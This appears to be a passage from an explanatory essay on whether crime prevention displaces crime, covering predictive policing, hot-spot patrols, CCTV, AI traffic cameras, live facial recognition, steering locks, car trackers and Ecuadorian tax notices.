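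In most of these programmes, the hot spots stay the same for weeks or months, and offenders can work out where they are. Predictive policing software can change the hot spots every few hours. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied an unnamed US city of more than a million people that used one such program, PredPol. PredPol divides the map into boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) square and estimates the crime risk in each from past crimes. In every police district, it picked the 24 riskiest boxes for each shift, and officers were supposed to go there between emergency calls.

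In November 2019 the city added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol predicted, which changed the boxes it sent to the police. The software kept calculating the old boxes, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that were sent to the police with boxes that were chosen in the same way but not sent.

When officers received a box, there were about 3 fewer serious crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. The total for that box and the eight surrounding it fell by 4.8 per 1,000, so the surrounding boxes had fewer crimes too. If the crimes had moved to those boxes, the total would have stayed the same. Jabri suggests that changing the boxes so often may reduce displacement, because offenders can't easily tell where the police will be. Nearly half of the boxes were on the list for fewer than six day shifts in about nine months.

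The study doesn't test this idea directly, since it didn't include any fixed hot spots for comparison. The city had no records of where patrol cars went, so Jabri had to infer that officers visited the boxes, partly from a rise in reports of gunshots there. Jabri also counted only crimes during the same shift, so the analysis would miss an offender who waited for the next one. A randomised trial of predictive policing in Philadelphia, which Braga and colleagues include in their review, is somewhat reassuring on that point. Marked police cars reduced property crime there by 31 per cent, with signs that the benefit lasted into the eight hours after the patrols ended. Unmarked cars made no significant difference.

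Jabri also found that the racial gap in arrests widened in and around the boxes, which crime counts don't measure. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell there, with no clear change for Black people. Patrols may also have recorded more traffic offences in the boxes, and such records can affect later predictions if the software uses them.

| Study | Extra policing | Area checked for displacement | Change at the patrolled places | Change nearby |
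|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisburd and colleagues, Jersey City | Intensive enforcement at two sites | Two rings around each site | Prostitution down almost 70%, drug activity down 55% in first month | Falls, not all significant |
| Blattman and colleagues, Bogotá | 77 minutes a day on 756 streets | Up to 250 m and 250–500 m | Small fall, not significant | Small rise, mainly in property crime, uncertain |
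| Cabrera and colleagues, Montevideo | About 109 minutes a day per cell | Adjacent 200 m cells | Robberies down 23% | No detectable change |
| Jabri, unnamed US city | Visits between calls to 24 boxes per district | Eight surrounding boxes | About 3 fewer serious crimes per 1,000 boxes | Slight fall |

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The Bogotá and Montevideo results differ less than they appear to, because Bogotá's estimates are consistent with no displacement and Montevideo's are consistent with quite a lot. The best estimates still point in different directions, and researchers have suggested several reasons.

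The typical hot-spot study has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Blattman and colleagues calculate that studies this small can't reliably detect spillovers of even 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations, which would be large, whereas theirs could detect 0.02. This is a good reason not to trust any one small study that reports no displacement. But low statistical power doesn't explain why small studies tend to find diffusion, since random error should push results in either direction equally often. Selective publication could explain some of this tendency. Pooling 40 tests makes up for much of the lack of power, although Blattman and colleagues think the pooled confidence intervals may be far too narrow.

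**Ring size.** Earlier studies mostly looked for displaced crime within 100 to 150 metres of the patrolled places, while Bogotá's inner band extended to 250. A thief who moved 200 metres away would be inside Bogotá's band but outside many of the others. Wider rings don't always reveal displacement, though. Montevideo's adjacent cells reached up to 200 metres from the patrolled ones and showed no increase in crime. Ring size probably matters most in combination with statistical power. Doubling a ring's radius roughly quadruples its area, so the same number of displaced crimes adds much less to each street and is harder to detect.

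Offenders may pass over the nearest unpatrolled street for a better one across town (**distant displacement**). None of the four studies in the table could measure this well. In Bogotá, it would raise crime on the distant comparison streets, which would make the patrols look more effective and hide some of the spillover. Blattman and colleagues cite work on Rio de Janeiro that found distant displacement when the police moved into favelas. In Jersey City, by contrast, the few people who moved went to scattered places that never became very busy. Distant displacement could mean that all four studies overestimate how well the patrols worked, but it can't explain why the Bogotá study found more displacement nearby than the others did.

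Bogotá patrolled hundreds of streets at once across the whole city, but it covered each neighbourhood thinly. The police insisted on no more than two patrolled segments in each patrol area, and an average area had 130, so offenders always had an unpatrolled street close by. The scale did help the researchers add up small effects. A trial that patrolled most of the streets in some neighbourhoods and none in others would better test whether wide coverage prevents displacement.

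**Type of offence.** Some of the other studies fit Blattman and colleagues' distinction between theft and fights. In Newark, robbery seemed to move, while violence as a whole fell nearby. In Camden, vehicle crime moved, but violent crime, drug crime and burglary fell nearby. Blattman and colleagues also cite drug traffickers in Mexico, who moved to neighbouring municipalities, and drunk drivers in India, who avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads.

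Motive can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers chose Jersey City's dealers and prostitutes because they needed money, yet few of them moved. Robbers in Montevideo presumably wanted money too. The ease of moving seems to matter as much, since a thief, unlike a dealer, can work on any street with people on it. This would explain the result in Jersey City and perhaps the one in Bogotá, but not the one in Montevideo, where robbers seem to have had as much choice of streets as in Bogotá.

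A low baseline of policing is not a convincing explanation for why extra patrols in Bogotá seemed to push crime onto nearby streets. Patrols might do this more easily in a city with few police, because the next street is then nearly free of risk for offenders. But Bogotá has about as many police per resident as the United States as a whole, and a little over half as many as New York or Chicago. Medellín, Colombia's second city, has about 60 per cent more police per resident than Bogotá, and a trial there also found small direct effects and no general benefit to nearby streets, though car theft fell both on the patrolled streets and near them. The possibility that Bogotá spread its patrols over streets with too little crime is not a convincing explanation either, since Blattman and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at the few hundred streets with the most crime.

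How police use their extra time may matter more than how many police were there before. In Bogotá, they spent longer on their ordinary duties. In Jersey City, their work put some offenders in jail for substantial periods, which also kept them from offending nearby. In the Campbell review, programmes that tried to change the conditions behind a crime problem had an average effect of 0.164, compared with 0.108 for programmes that mainly increased ordinary policing. But police in Montevideo and in the city Jabri studied also relied largely on patrols, and neither city had detectable displacement.

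No single explanation fits every result. The choice model predicts the most displacement where motive is strong, alternatives are easy and police coverage is narrow. This prediction fits Bogotá's property crime better than Montevideo's robberies.

### Are the effects large enough to matter?

An average effect of 0.132 seems small, and it was only about 0.05 in another review, limited to 19 randomised studies. Braga and Weisburd (2020) reply in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* that Cohen's *d* is the wrong measure. It suits psychology experiments better than crime counts, because its value depends on whether researchers count crimes by the week or the year and by the block or the district.

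Braga and Weisburd prefer to compare percentage changes. Suppose crime falls from 100 incidents to 80 at the patrolled places and from 100 to 95 at the comparison places. The patrolled places then have 80/95, or 84 per cent, of the crime expected without the patrols, a reduction of 16 per cent. They applied this method to 60 tests from 53 studies and found an average reduction of 16 per cent, about twice the 8.1 per cent that Cohen's *d* implied.

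This is a good answer to the complaint that the effects at hot spots are trivial, but a weaker answer to the Bogotá results. A larger reduction at the patrolled places does not show what happens around them, and it may still be small for the city as a whole. The 1,919 streets in the Bogotá trial had 21 per cent of the city's reported crime. If crime was spread proportionally among them, the 756 patrolled streets had about 8 per cent. A 16 per cent reduction on those streets, with no displacement, would lower crime in the whole city by about 1.3 per cent.

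Bogotá's limit of 2 to 3 per cent leaves room for a gain that small, but it makes a wide diffusion of benefits hard to believe. If the streets within 250 metres had half of the city's crime, a 5 per cent fall on them would have added 2.5 points and brought the total to 3.8 per cent, which is above that limit.

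## Moving away from cameras, from CCTV to facial recognition

Unlike a patrol, a fixed camera doesn't move, so offenders can work out where its view ends and act just beyond it. It also records images that can identify someone weeks later. If an operator is watching live, a guard or police officer may arrive during the offence.

In the choice model, the recorded picture raises the probability of detection (*d*). A quick response reduces the value of the offence (*b*), because a thief who has to run may leave the bag behind. The visible boundary makes moving easier, which lowers *m*. Cameras could therefore produce more displacement than patrols do, unless the quick response deters people altogether.

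### What forty years of CCTV studies found

The main evidence on closed-circuit television (CCTV), the ordinary kind of security camera, is a 2019 review by Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* lists its results beside those of four other reviews. The 2019 review covers 76 studies from 1977 to 2017, which on average found a modest fall in crime. Of the 50 studies that looked for displacement, six found it, 15 found diffusion of benefits, and most found neither. As with hot spots, a study can find neither because the surrounding streets had too little crime for a change to show.

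CCTV schemes significantly reduced crime when operators watched the pictures live (active monitoring), but not when the cameras only recorded (passive monitoring). This suggests that offenders worry more about a guard turning up than about being recorded. But nobody assigned the operators at random, and a town that pays people to watch screens may also pay for better lighting and more guards. The review found larger effects where several other measures accompanied the cameras, so those measures may explain some of the reduction attributed to live monitoring.

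The same doubt applies to car parks, where the review found the largest and most consistent effects. An earlier review, by Welsh and Farrington (2009), found that crime fell by 51 per cent in car parks, against 16 per cent across all settings. Alexandrie (2017) included only randomised and natural experiments, in which something other than the crime rate decides which places get cameras. He found falls of 24 to 28 per cent in streets and urban subway stations and none in parking facilities. He had only seven studies, so the parking result must rest on very few. Still, some of the fall credited to cameras in car parks may be due to whatever else the owners installed.

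### Pickpockets in the Stockholm subway

Stockholm's subway stations had no surveillance cameras before 2006, and by the end of 2008 all 100 had them. *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Priks, 2015) compares stations that already had cameras with stations still waiting for theirs. The order of installation had little to do with crime. The transit authority began with some underground stations that had a single exit, and after that the order depended partly on how long each permit took, from 48 to 184 days.

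The cameras had no detectable effect across the whole system, but at 17 stations in the city centre, recorded crime fell by about 25 per cent, or almost three crimes per station per month. The fall was immediate and lasting. Pickpocketing fell by a little over 20 per cent. Robbery fell by perhaps 60 per cent, but there were only 271 robberies in the data and the result disappears in some versions of the analysis. Drug offences and assaults didn't change.

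Priks had expected this pattern. Pickpockets plan ahead, notice warning signs and leave behind a victim who may ask the police to check the recording. A drug deal has no victim to complain, and people who get into fights aren't paying attention to signs. The drug figures are harder to interpret, because police learn of most drug offences by looking for them. If the cameras helped them look, recorded offences could have stayed steady even as actual offences fell.

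Offenders could avoid the cameras by moving just outside the stations, where the authority wasn't allowed to film. Priks used police reports to count crimes at places by the entrances, such as bus stops and bicycle stands. At the central stations these rose by about 130 per cent, from roughly three a year per station to seven. Each station had about 34 fewer crimes a year inside, so around an eighth of those crimes seem to have moved outside (Priks rounds this up to 15 per cent). Pickpocketing outside the stations roughly quadrupled. Drug offences and assaults, which the cameras hadn't deterred, didn't rise there, which makes a general increase in crime near the entrances a less likely explanation.

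The numbers are very small, though, and for the central stations alone the rise in total crime is statistically significant only when busier stations are given more weight. The method would also miss a pickpocket who moved from the subway to a department store. A pickpocket who moved to a central station that did not yet have cameras would make the cameras look more effective. The 15 per cent is therefore closer to an uncertain minimum than to an estimate of all displacement.

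Two differences may explain why the cameras had no effect in the suburbs. Pickpocketing, which cameras deter, made up 16 per cent of crime at central stations but 8 per cent elsewhere. Guards and police also patrolled closer to the central stations, so when a passenger phoned the call centre and staff used the cameras to direct guards, the guards took longer to reach the suburbs. Priks can't separate the two explanations, but slow guards would fit the poor record of passive schemes. Signs may also matter. Stockholm had them at every entrance and platform, while an earlier trial in Montreal, which put cameras without signs in 13 of 54 stations, found no deterrent effect.

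### Eleven years in Newark, and a comparison of Chinese cities

*Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2025) followed a large CCTV scheme in Newark, New Jersey, for 11 years. It compared the filmed areas with a mixture of unfilmed areas, weighted to resemble the filmed ones before the cameras went up. Its p-values give the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the cameras had made no difference. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

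| Period | Car theft in filmed areas | Signs of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | Fell, but not conclusively (*p* = 0.08) | Robbery (*p* = 0.09) |
| Years 3–4 | Fell significantly | None highlighted |
| Years 9–11 | Effect had decayed | Theft from cars (*p* = 0.06) |

An evaluator who stopped after two years would have had nothing conclusive to report. The displacement results are suggestive at best, because testing several crimes over several periods will produce a few p-values below 0.1 by chance. Still, thefts from cars showed signs of moving elsewhere only after nine years. Piza and colleagues suggest that with fixed cameras, offenders can look inconspicuous while in view and commit crimes nearby when they get the chance.

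Studying whole cities avoids some of the problems with rings and boundaries. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, used data from 2014 to 2019, when Chinese cities were installing cameras on a massive scale. A simple comparison would mislead if cities bought more cameras because crime was rising, so the study relied on differences in camera coverage that arose because some cities already had camera manufacturers. This works if the manufacturers affected crime only through the cameras. That is hard to prove, since a city with an electronics industry may differ in other ways.

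Crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser camera networks. Crime moving from filmed to unfilmed streets within a city can't explain this, because it would still count in the city's total, but crime moving to other cities could explain part of it.

The fall was larger for crimes committed in public view. Deterrence would explain this, because street cameras don't cover the inside of homes. But the same pattern would appear if some offenders switched from visible crimes to hidden ones, which would keep the figures for hidden crime from falling as far. Because crime fell overall, a complete switch is unlikely, but a partial one would be hard to rule out without following individual offenders.

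### AI traffic cameras that watch for thirty offences

*Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (Cheng, Dong and Pang, 2025) studies a city of about 13 million people in southern China that was installing two kinds of traffic camera between 2014 and 2016. The conventional kind takes a few photographs when a sensor under the road picks up a moving vehicle. It detects only two offences, running a red light and going backwards. The advanced kind films all the time, and its machine-learning software detects about thirty offences, including speeding and driving in the wrong lane.

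The study followed 1,564 junctions for 36 months. The comparison junctions got cameras only after 2016 and were chosen on the reasoning that the city thought they needed cameras too. The outcome measure was the number of accidents within 100 metres, taken from police reports. It was independent of the cameras because the police wrote up accidents whether or not a camera had detected anything.

Accidents fell by 8.3 per cent near the advanced cameras, and the fall persisted. The percentage is rough because the researchers added one to each monthly count before taking logarithms, and most counts were zero or one. Conventional cameras had no detectable effect on total accidents, but they reduced accidents caused by the two offences they can detect. Accidents involving drunk or unlicensed drivers, which neither kind of camera can detect, didn't change significantly. Drivers seem to have adjusted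 their behaviour to what the cameras could detect.

To test for displacement, Cheng and colleagues looked at accidents between 100 and 300 metres from each junction and found no significant change. They also found that the effect didn't fade, which they take as evidence against displacement in time. Their conclusion that accidents didn't simply move is plausible, because few people make a trip in order to run a red light, and a detour to avoid the camera would usually take more time than running the light saves. The distance also suits a test for the kangaroo effect, in which drivers speed up again after a camera.

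However, the test isn't sensitive enough to settle the matter. By the study's calculations, an advanced camera prevents about one accident every two years at each junction. Even if all those accidents had moved to the outer zone, they would be spread over eight times the area. Police also recorded accident locations less accurately away from junctions. A driver who took a different route would probably be more than 300 metres away, and one who committed the same offences elsewhere without crashing wouldn't be in the data.

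One result suggested diffusion. Some junctions already had a conventional camera when the city installed an advanced one 100 to 300 metres away, at a neighbouring junction. At the junctions with conventional cameras, accidents linked to offences that only the advanced camera could fully detect fell by 8.5 per cent on one method and 16 per cent on another, though the smaller estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Cheng and colleagues point out that the two kinds of camera look alike. Drivers fined by the advanced camera may have thought the conventional one had caught them and started behaving better in front of it.

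The nearby junctions that improved had less capable cameras, but INFORMS's *AI Traffic Enforcement Minimizes Crashes Without Shifting Risk, Study Finds* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, quotes Cheng as saying that the advanced cameras reduce accidents "even in nearby areas without cameras". A city that removed its old cameras, or made the new ones look different, might lose this benefit. The advanced cameras also usually came with lighting devices, and their effect was larger at night. Better light may therefore explain some of the improvement, although the study attributes the night-time result to cameras working when few police are about.

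### Facial recognition in Croydon and Essex

Live facial recognition software compares the face of each passer-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, and alerts nearby officers when it finds a likely match. It doesn't detect offences, so a shoplifter who isn't on the list runs no extra risk from the software, though the officers' presence may be a deterrent. People on the list have a strong reason to avoid a deployment, and can often do so easily by coming back the next day. Essex Police normally publish the date and place of each deployment several days ahead, and the force accepts that avoiding one is not in itself grounds for stopping a person.

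Both wanted people and crime could therefore move away from the cameras. If wanted people stay away for an afternoon, the police make fewer arrests, but their absence alone doesn't prevent or move any crime. Evaluators can't use arrest counts to tell whether crime has moved, or crime counts to tell whether wanted people are avoiding the cameras.

Two British police forces have figures on both arrests and crime. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* gives the figures for a trial in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Jennings (2026) gives the totals for Essex in *Equality impact assessment*.

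| | Croydon | Essex |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | On lampposts and similar structures at both ends of the high street | On vans, at various places in the county |
| Deployments | 24 | 76 |
| Faces scanned | More than 470,000 | About 2.6 million |
| Arrests | 173 | 120 |
| Arrests per deployment | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Reported effect on crime | 10.5% lower than a year earlier | No noticeable effect |

The Croydon cameras ran only during the 24 operations. With 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes, they ran for about 100 of the nearly 4,400 hours in six months, so they were off about 98 per cent of the time. If they caused a fall of 10.5 per cent, their effect must have lasted well beyond the operations, or the arrests must have removed some very active offenders. This is possible, since 61 per cent of the offences linked to the arrests had taken place in Croydon.

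The Met's comparison can't show whether people moved away from the cameras in Croydon. The force compared six months with the same six months a year earlier but didn't include a similar area, so the fall in crime might have happened across London. Croydon was also a crime hotspot when the police chose it, and places chosen when crime is unusually high tend to improve anyway. HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK* had reported a 12 per cent fall after three months. The Met also reported a 21 per cent fall in violence against women and girls, but Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) noted that the force gave no evidence directly linking this to the cameras.

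The Croydon figure does not show whether crime was displaced, because it would still be 10.5 per cent if half of the missing crimes had moved to the next shopping street. Checking for displacement would require, at a minimum, crime counts for the surrounding streets. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the Met had still not released its full evaluation in June 2026. The Met told Statewatch that its annual report, due around October, would include information on the project.

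Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge wrote *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026) for Essex Police. It combines three studies from the first half of 2025, including one on whether deployments affected crime levels, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, summarises that study's finding as "no noticeable impact on crime" during or after deployments. Essex Police's own summary, *Live Facial Recognition*, covers accuracy and doesn't mention crime levels.

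A study designed to test the effect on crime deserves more weight than a year-on-year figure from the force that runs the cameras. But a campaigner's phrase, "no noticeable impact", doesn't include the margin of error. It could mean that the study found good evidence of no effect, or that its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful reduction. A van that visits a town for an afternoon would have to change behaviour a great deal to affect crime figures noticeably. If crime really didn't fall where the vans parked, there were no prevented crimes that could have moved elsewhere, so the result would be little evidence of how offenders might respond to cameras that did reduce crime.

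The two results don't necessarily conflict. Police in Croydon returned repeatedly to the same high street and made over four times as many arrests per deployment as police in Essex, who spread their visits thinly. The Croydon deployments could therefore have affected crime even though the Essex ones did not.

The Cambridge researchers also paid actors to walk past the cameras. At the setting Essex uses, the system recognised 50.7 per cent of the actors on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested the same software on footage recorded during earlier police operations, where it recognised 89 per cent. The actors had no reason to avoid a match, so strategic adaptation can't explain the gap. Lighting and other conditions are more likely causes, since both studies found that surroundings affected performance. An evaluator who assumed a detection rate of 89 per cent and later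 measured 50 might wrongly conclude that wanted people had learned to avoid recognition.

A lower detection rate also gives wanted people less reason to move away from cameras. The reason is stronger for those who are Black, because the Cambridge test found the system significantly more likely to recognise Black participants. Bland told Liberty Investigates that this finding warranted further investigation (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). Essex Police paused deployments after receiving the Cambridge results but have since resumed them.

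In June 2026 the Met announced that it would expand its use of live facial recognition, with static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Its *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* says officers can reposition the cameras when they see "shifts in crime patterns or tactics". Moving them could make it harder for people to learn where coverage ends, as Jabri suggested of patrol boxes that change every shift. It would also put cameras wherever crime had just risen, which makes a later fall harder to interpret. To detect displacement, the Met would need to record where each camera was and when, and count crimes on nearby and distant streets.

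## Switching to unmonitored targets, methods and online services

A thief avoiding a protected car can steal an unprotected one on the same street, and an evaluator who counts crimes only in the surrounding streets will miss the switch. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises Guerette and Bowers's review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention. Nearly half of the 572 checks for displacement in those evaluations were for crime moving to other places.

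| What might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only in the place row. In the other 300 checks combined, researchers found displacement 28 per cent of the time and diffusion 17 per cent. The figures don't measure how much displacement occurred, and researchers probably checked where they already expected it. They may also have missed switches to offences that victims rarely report. Still, the reassuring results from hot-spot policing may not apply to people who change targets or methods.

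### Steering locks and older cars

Britain's steering column locks are the best-known case of a switch between targets. The locks engage when the driver removes the key, and from January 1971 all new cars had them. *Crime As Opportunity*, a 1976 Home Office study by Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, sampled cars from London police records, taking up to 40 recent cases from each of 23 police stations in 1969, before the locks, and again in 1973. The fall from 20.9 to 5.1 per cent mentioned earlier comes from this sample and covers cars up to three years old, whose share of the cars on the road had grown slightly. The share of new models among stolen motorcycles and commercial vehicles, which had no such locks, went up, so thieves hadn't lost interest in new vehicles generally.

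The original figures show a steep rise in car theft over this period, although the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes the overall rate as roughly constant. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that vehicle thefts across the country were 42 per cent higher in 1973 than in 1969. In London they were about 80 per cent higher in 1974 than in 1970, while other serious crime rose by 22 per cent. The risk to a new car in London fell to about a third of its earlier level, and the risk to an older car nearly doubled.

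A rough calculation shows how much of this could have been displacement. Suppose London had 100 car thefts in 1969 and, in line with the national figure, 142 in 1973. At the sample's percentages, thefts of new cars would have fallen from 21 to 7 and those of older cars would have risen from 79 to 135.

If the locks only redirected thieves, there would have been 142 thefts without them too, about 30 of them of new cars. About 23 thefts would therefore have moved to older cars, and something else would have caused the other 33 of the 56 extra thefts of older cars. If no thieves switched, thefts of older cars would have risen to 135 anyway. Without locks, thefts of new cars would presumably have risen at the same rate, to about 36, so the locks would have prevented nearly 30 thefts.

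The London figures fit both accounts, because older cars were both the obvious alternative for thieves and the researchers' only comparison. Mayhew and colleagues reasonably concluded that part of the increased risk to older cars was probably due to displacement. The stronger claim that displacement cancelled most of the gain may be true, but these figures don't establish it.

Switching was easy. London still had about 1.2 million cars without locks in 1973, and thieves took one in 32 of them. Mayhew and colleagues expected switching to become harder as old cars were scrapped. They estimated that 81 per cent of London's cars would have locks by 1980, and that thieves would then have to take one in 13 of the rest to steal the same number. They doubted that owners and insurers would tolerate that rate of theft.

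Vehicle theft levelled off as the locks spread, though it didn't fall. In the 1980s, the rate of vehicle theft in England and Wales rose by only about a fifth, while the rate of theft *from* vehicles doubled. Webb considers whether thieves had switched from taking the car to taking what was in it. Some may have, but car stereos were also becoming more attractive to thieves, and victims reported 40 per cent of thefts from vehicles in 1987, compared with 30 per cent in 1981. That change in reporting alone would raise the recorded figure by a third.

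The police were also recovering a smaller share of stolen cars. This suggests that the locks had deterred people who wanted a ride home more than people who wanted to sell the car, though some of the unrecovered cars probably involved insurance fraud.

West Germany left thieves fewer alternatives by requiring locks on new cars and motorcycles from July 1961 and on existing ones within a year. Vehicle thefts in 1963 were 20 per cent lower than in 1960. Mayhew and colleagues had reported a much larger fall in car theft, but Webb explains that the German figures they used counted motorcycles in the earlier year and left them out in the later one. This change in counting exaggerated the apparent effect of the locks.

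Britain's 1973 helmet law, which like the later German one covered all motorcycles at once, unintentionally had a similar effect. In the following year, thefts of two-wheelers in London fell by 24 per cent, from 5,280 to 3,997, while thefts of other vehicles rose by 35 per cent. A few of those other thefts may have been displaced from two-wheelers.

According to *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a later Home Office report, steering locks slowed the rise in car theft but did not stop it, and manufacturers then added alarms, central locking and electronic immobilisers. The report considers immobilisers the most important of these. In a study of the United States, Farrell credits them with three decades of falling car theft.

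### Hidden and visible car trackers

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. If the owner reports the car stolen, the transmitter is switched on remotely and searchers follow the signal. In the United States, LoJack cars had no sticker or other outward sign, so a thief couldn't tell which ones to avoid.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available, with no appreciable change in other crimes. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), NBER's summary of their working paper, reports one fewer theft a year for every three LoJacks in central cities. It adds that buyers and their insurers received less than 10 per cent of the benefit. Almost all of the rest went to other car owners, because thieves were now more nervous about stealing their cars.

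One theft for every three trackers is a surprisingly large effect, since the average car is stolen far less often than once in three years. This may be partly because professional thieves handle many cars. *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, gives the example of a "chop shop", a garage that breaks up stolen cars for parts. If 3 per cent of cars have trackers and the garage takes in 50 cars a year, the chance that at least one has a tracker is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78 per cent. With 100 cars, it is 95 per cent. One tracked car can lead police to the whole operation, and in Los Angeles, LoJack had helped to break up 53 chop shops.

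In Mexico, thieves knew much more about which cars had the device. Under an exclusive deal with LoJack's Mexican distributor, Ford began in 2001 to put trackers in every new car of certain models sold in four states. Ford dealers advertised this heavily. The transmitters were as well hidden as in the United States, but thieves could tell which cars had them by recognising the model.

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurance records from 1999 to 2004 to follow thefts by model and state. The risk of theft for cars fitted with LoJack fell by 48 per cent, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without LoJack, the risk for the same models rose by 52 per cent, or about 22 thefts a year, so about 18 per cent of the thefts prevented in one place moved to another. Most of these seem to have moved to the nearest states, where the risk for these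 models rose by 156 per cent. The increases in states further away weren't statistically significant.

British thieves had apparently switched to other cars in the same city, while Mexican thieves stole the same models in other states. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes the difference to the trade in stolen parts. A thief who wants transport can take any car, but a garage that needs a door for a Ford Windstar has to get it from another Windstar.

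However, the 18 per cent covers only one group of cars. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear change in thefts of other models in the LoJack states, but thieves took nearly 3,900 of those a year, so even a small percentage change would involve many cars. The best estimate is a fall of 298 thefts, with a 95 per cent margin of error from about 760 fewer to 165 more. An increase of 165 would more than cancel the 119 thefts prevented. The study gives good evidence that some thefts moved to other states, but it can't establish the total effect.

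### Why visibility changes the direction of the spillover

Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, models how the same tracking device can help other car owners in one country and harm them in another. In a simpler version of the model, suppose getting caught costs a thief $1,000. The chance of getting caught is 10 per cent with an ordinary car and 90 per cent with a tracked one, and one car in five has a tracker.

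If thieves can see which cars have trackers, they steal ordinary ones instead. The expected cost of stealing an ordinary car is still $100, the same as for any car before trackers existed, so no thief has a reason to stop. The same number of thefts is now spread over four cars instead of five, which raises the risk to each ordinary car by a quarter.

If thieves can't see the trackers, every car carries the average risk:

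*0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%*

The expected cost of stealing any car is now $260, so a thief who would gain $150 from a car doesn't steal one. If the trackers were visible, the same thief would steal an ordinary car. Ordinary cars therefore become safer even though their owners haven't bought trackers.

In the choice model, visible trackers raise the expected penalty (*dF*) for stealing some cars but leave untracked cars beside them, so the cost of moving (*m*) is close to zero. Hidden trackers raise the expected penalty for stealing any of the cars. Thieves still have to know that trackers exist, so hiding the devices works best when the programme is well known.

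The example exaggerates the harm from visible protection because its unprotected cars are as valuable and as easy to find as the protected ones. Where unprotected cars are less valuable or harder to find, some thieves will stop stealing. A visible device can therefore work well once nearly every car has it, as in West Germany.

Evidence from Mexico suggests that uncertainty about which cars are protected can account for much of the deterrence, even at lower coverage. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 to keep the service, and only 60 per cent did. Thieves couldn't tell who had paid. The risk of theft was 51 per cent lower in the first year and still 44 per cent lower in the second. But thieves may not have known that the service could lapse.

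Whether thieves can see a car tracker also affects how an evaluator should test it. With hidden trackers, thieves choose tracked and ordinary cars at the same rate, so a comparison of the two will show no effect even if theft has halved across the city. With visible trackers, thieves can switch to cars without them, so the same comparison exaggerates the benefit, as a comparison with an adjacent area does when crime moves there. These errors could lead a city to cancel a useful programme or keep a useless one. Whether trackers are hidden or visible, the evaluator needs to compare theft across whole cities or regions, including cars without trackers.

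### Ecuadorian firms that corrected one number and changed another

People can also keep the same target and change the method. After British post offices put up barriers to stop robbers from reaching over the counter, some robbers tried using sledgehammers, which was harder and didn't work well. On a tax return, by contrast, changing the method may only require typing a number into a different box.

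In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority e-mailed almost 8,000 notices to firms whose reported revenue was lower than implied by third-party records, such as customers' purchase reports and data from credit card companies. The notices asked each firm to file a corrected return for a past year. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, compared the returns from before and after the notices. The year's sales and purchases had already happened, so firms could change only what they reported.

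Most firms carried on as before, and only 11 to 19 per cent filed a correction, depending on the round of notices. Some e-mails never arrived, and the authority couldn't legally prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice unless it had delivered one by hand.

Firms that did raise their reported revenue tended to admit what the authority already knew. In the two rounds where the notice gave the authority's figure, they added about 93 cents for each dollar of the gap between that figure and what they had reported, and more than a third of the firms that filed corrections matched the figure exactly. In the round where the notice gave no figure, they added only 36 cents per dollar.

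But for every extra dollar of revenue, the firms also reported 96 cents of extra costs. Ecuador taxes profit, which is revenue minus costs, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Take a firm with a gap of $100,000:

| Change on the corrected return | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $93,000 |
| Extra costs (96% of that) | $89,280 |
| Extra taxable profit | $3,720 |

Carrillo and colleagues estimate the gain at 3.7 cents of taxable profit per dollar of the gap. Firms had to share 15 per cent of profit with employees and pay 25 per cent tax on the rest, so the government would get about $790 from the firm in the table.

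Carrillo and colleagues argue that forgetfulness is not the main explanation for the new costs. The costs might have been real, since a firm that forgot some sales could also have forgotten what it spent to make them. But over half of the gaps were larger than $50,000, and 28 per cent of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue at all, which is unlikely to be an oversight. Firms also tended to put the new costs in categories that are hard to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs".

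In their model, though, if auditors look for low profit margins, a firm does best to leave out both revenue and costs, so that it looks small but normally profitable. Among Ecuadorian returns in general, 26 per cent reported *lower* costs than third parties did, so some of the 96 cents may have been genuine costs that firms had deliberately left out. Either way, the notices brought in little extra tax, and only an expensive audit could separate the genuine costs from the invented ones.

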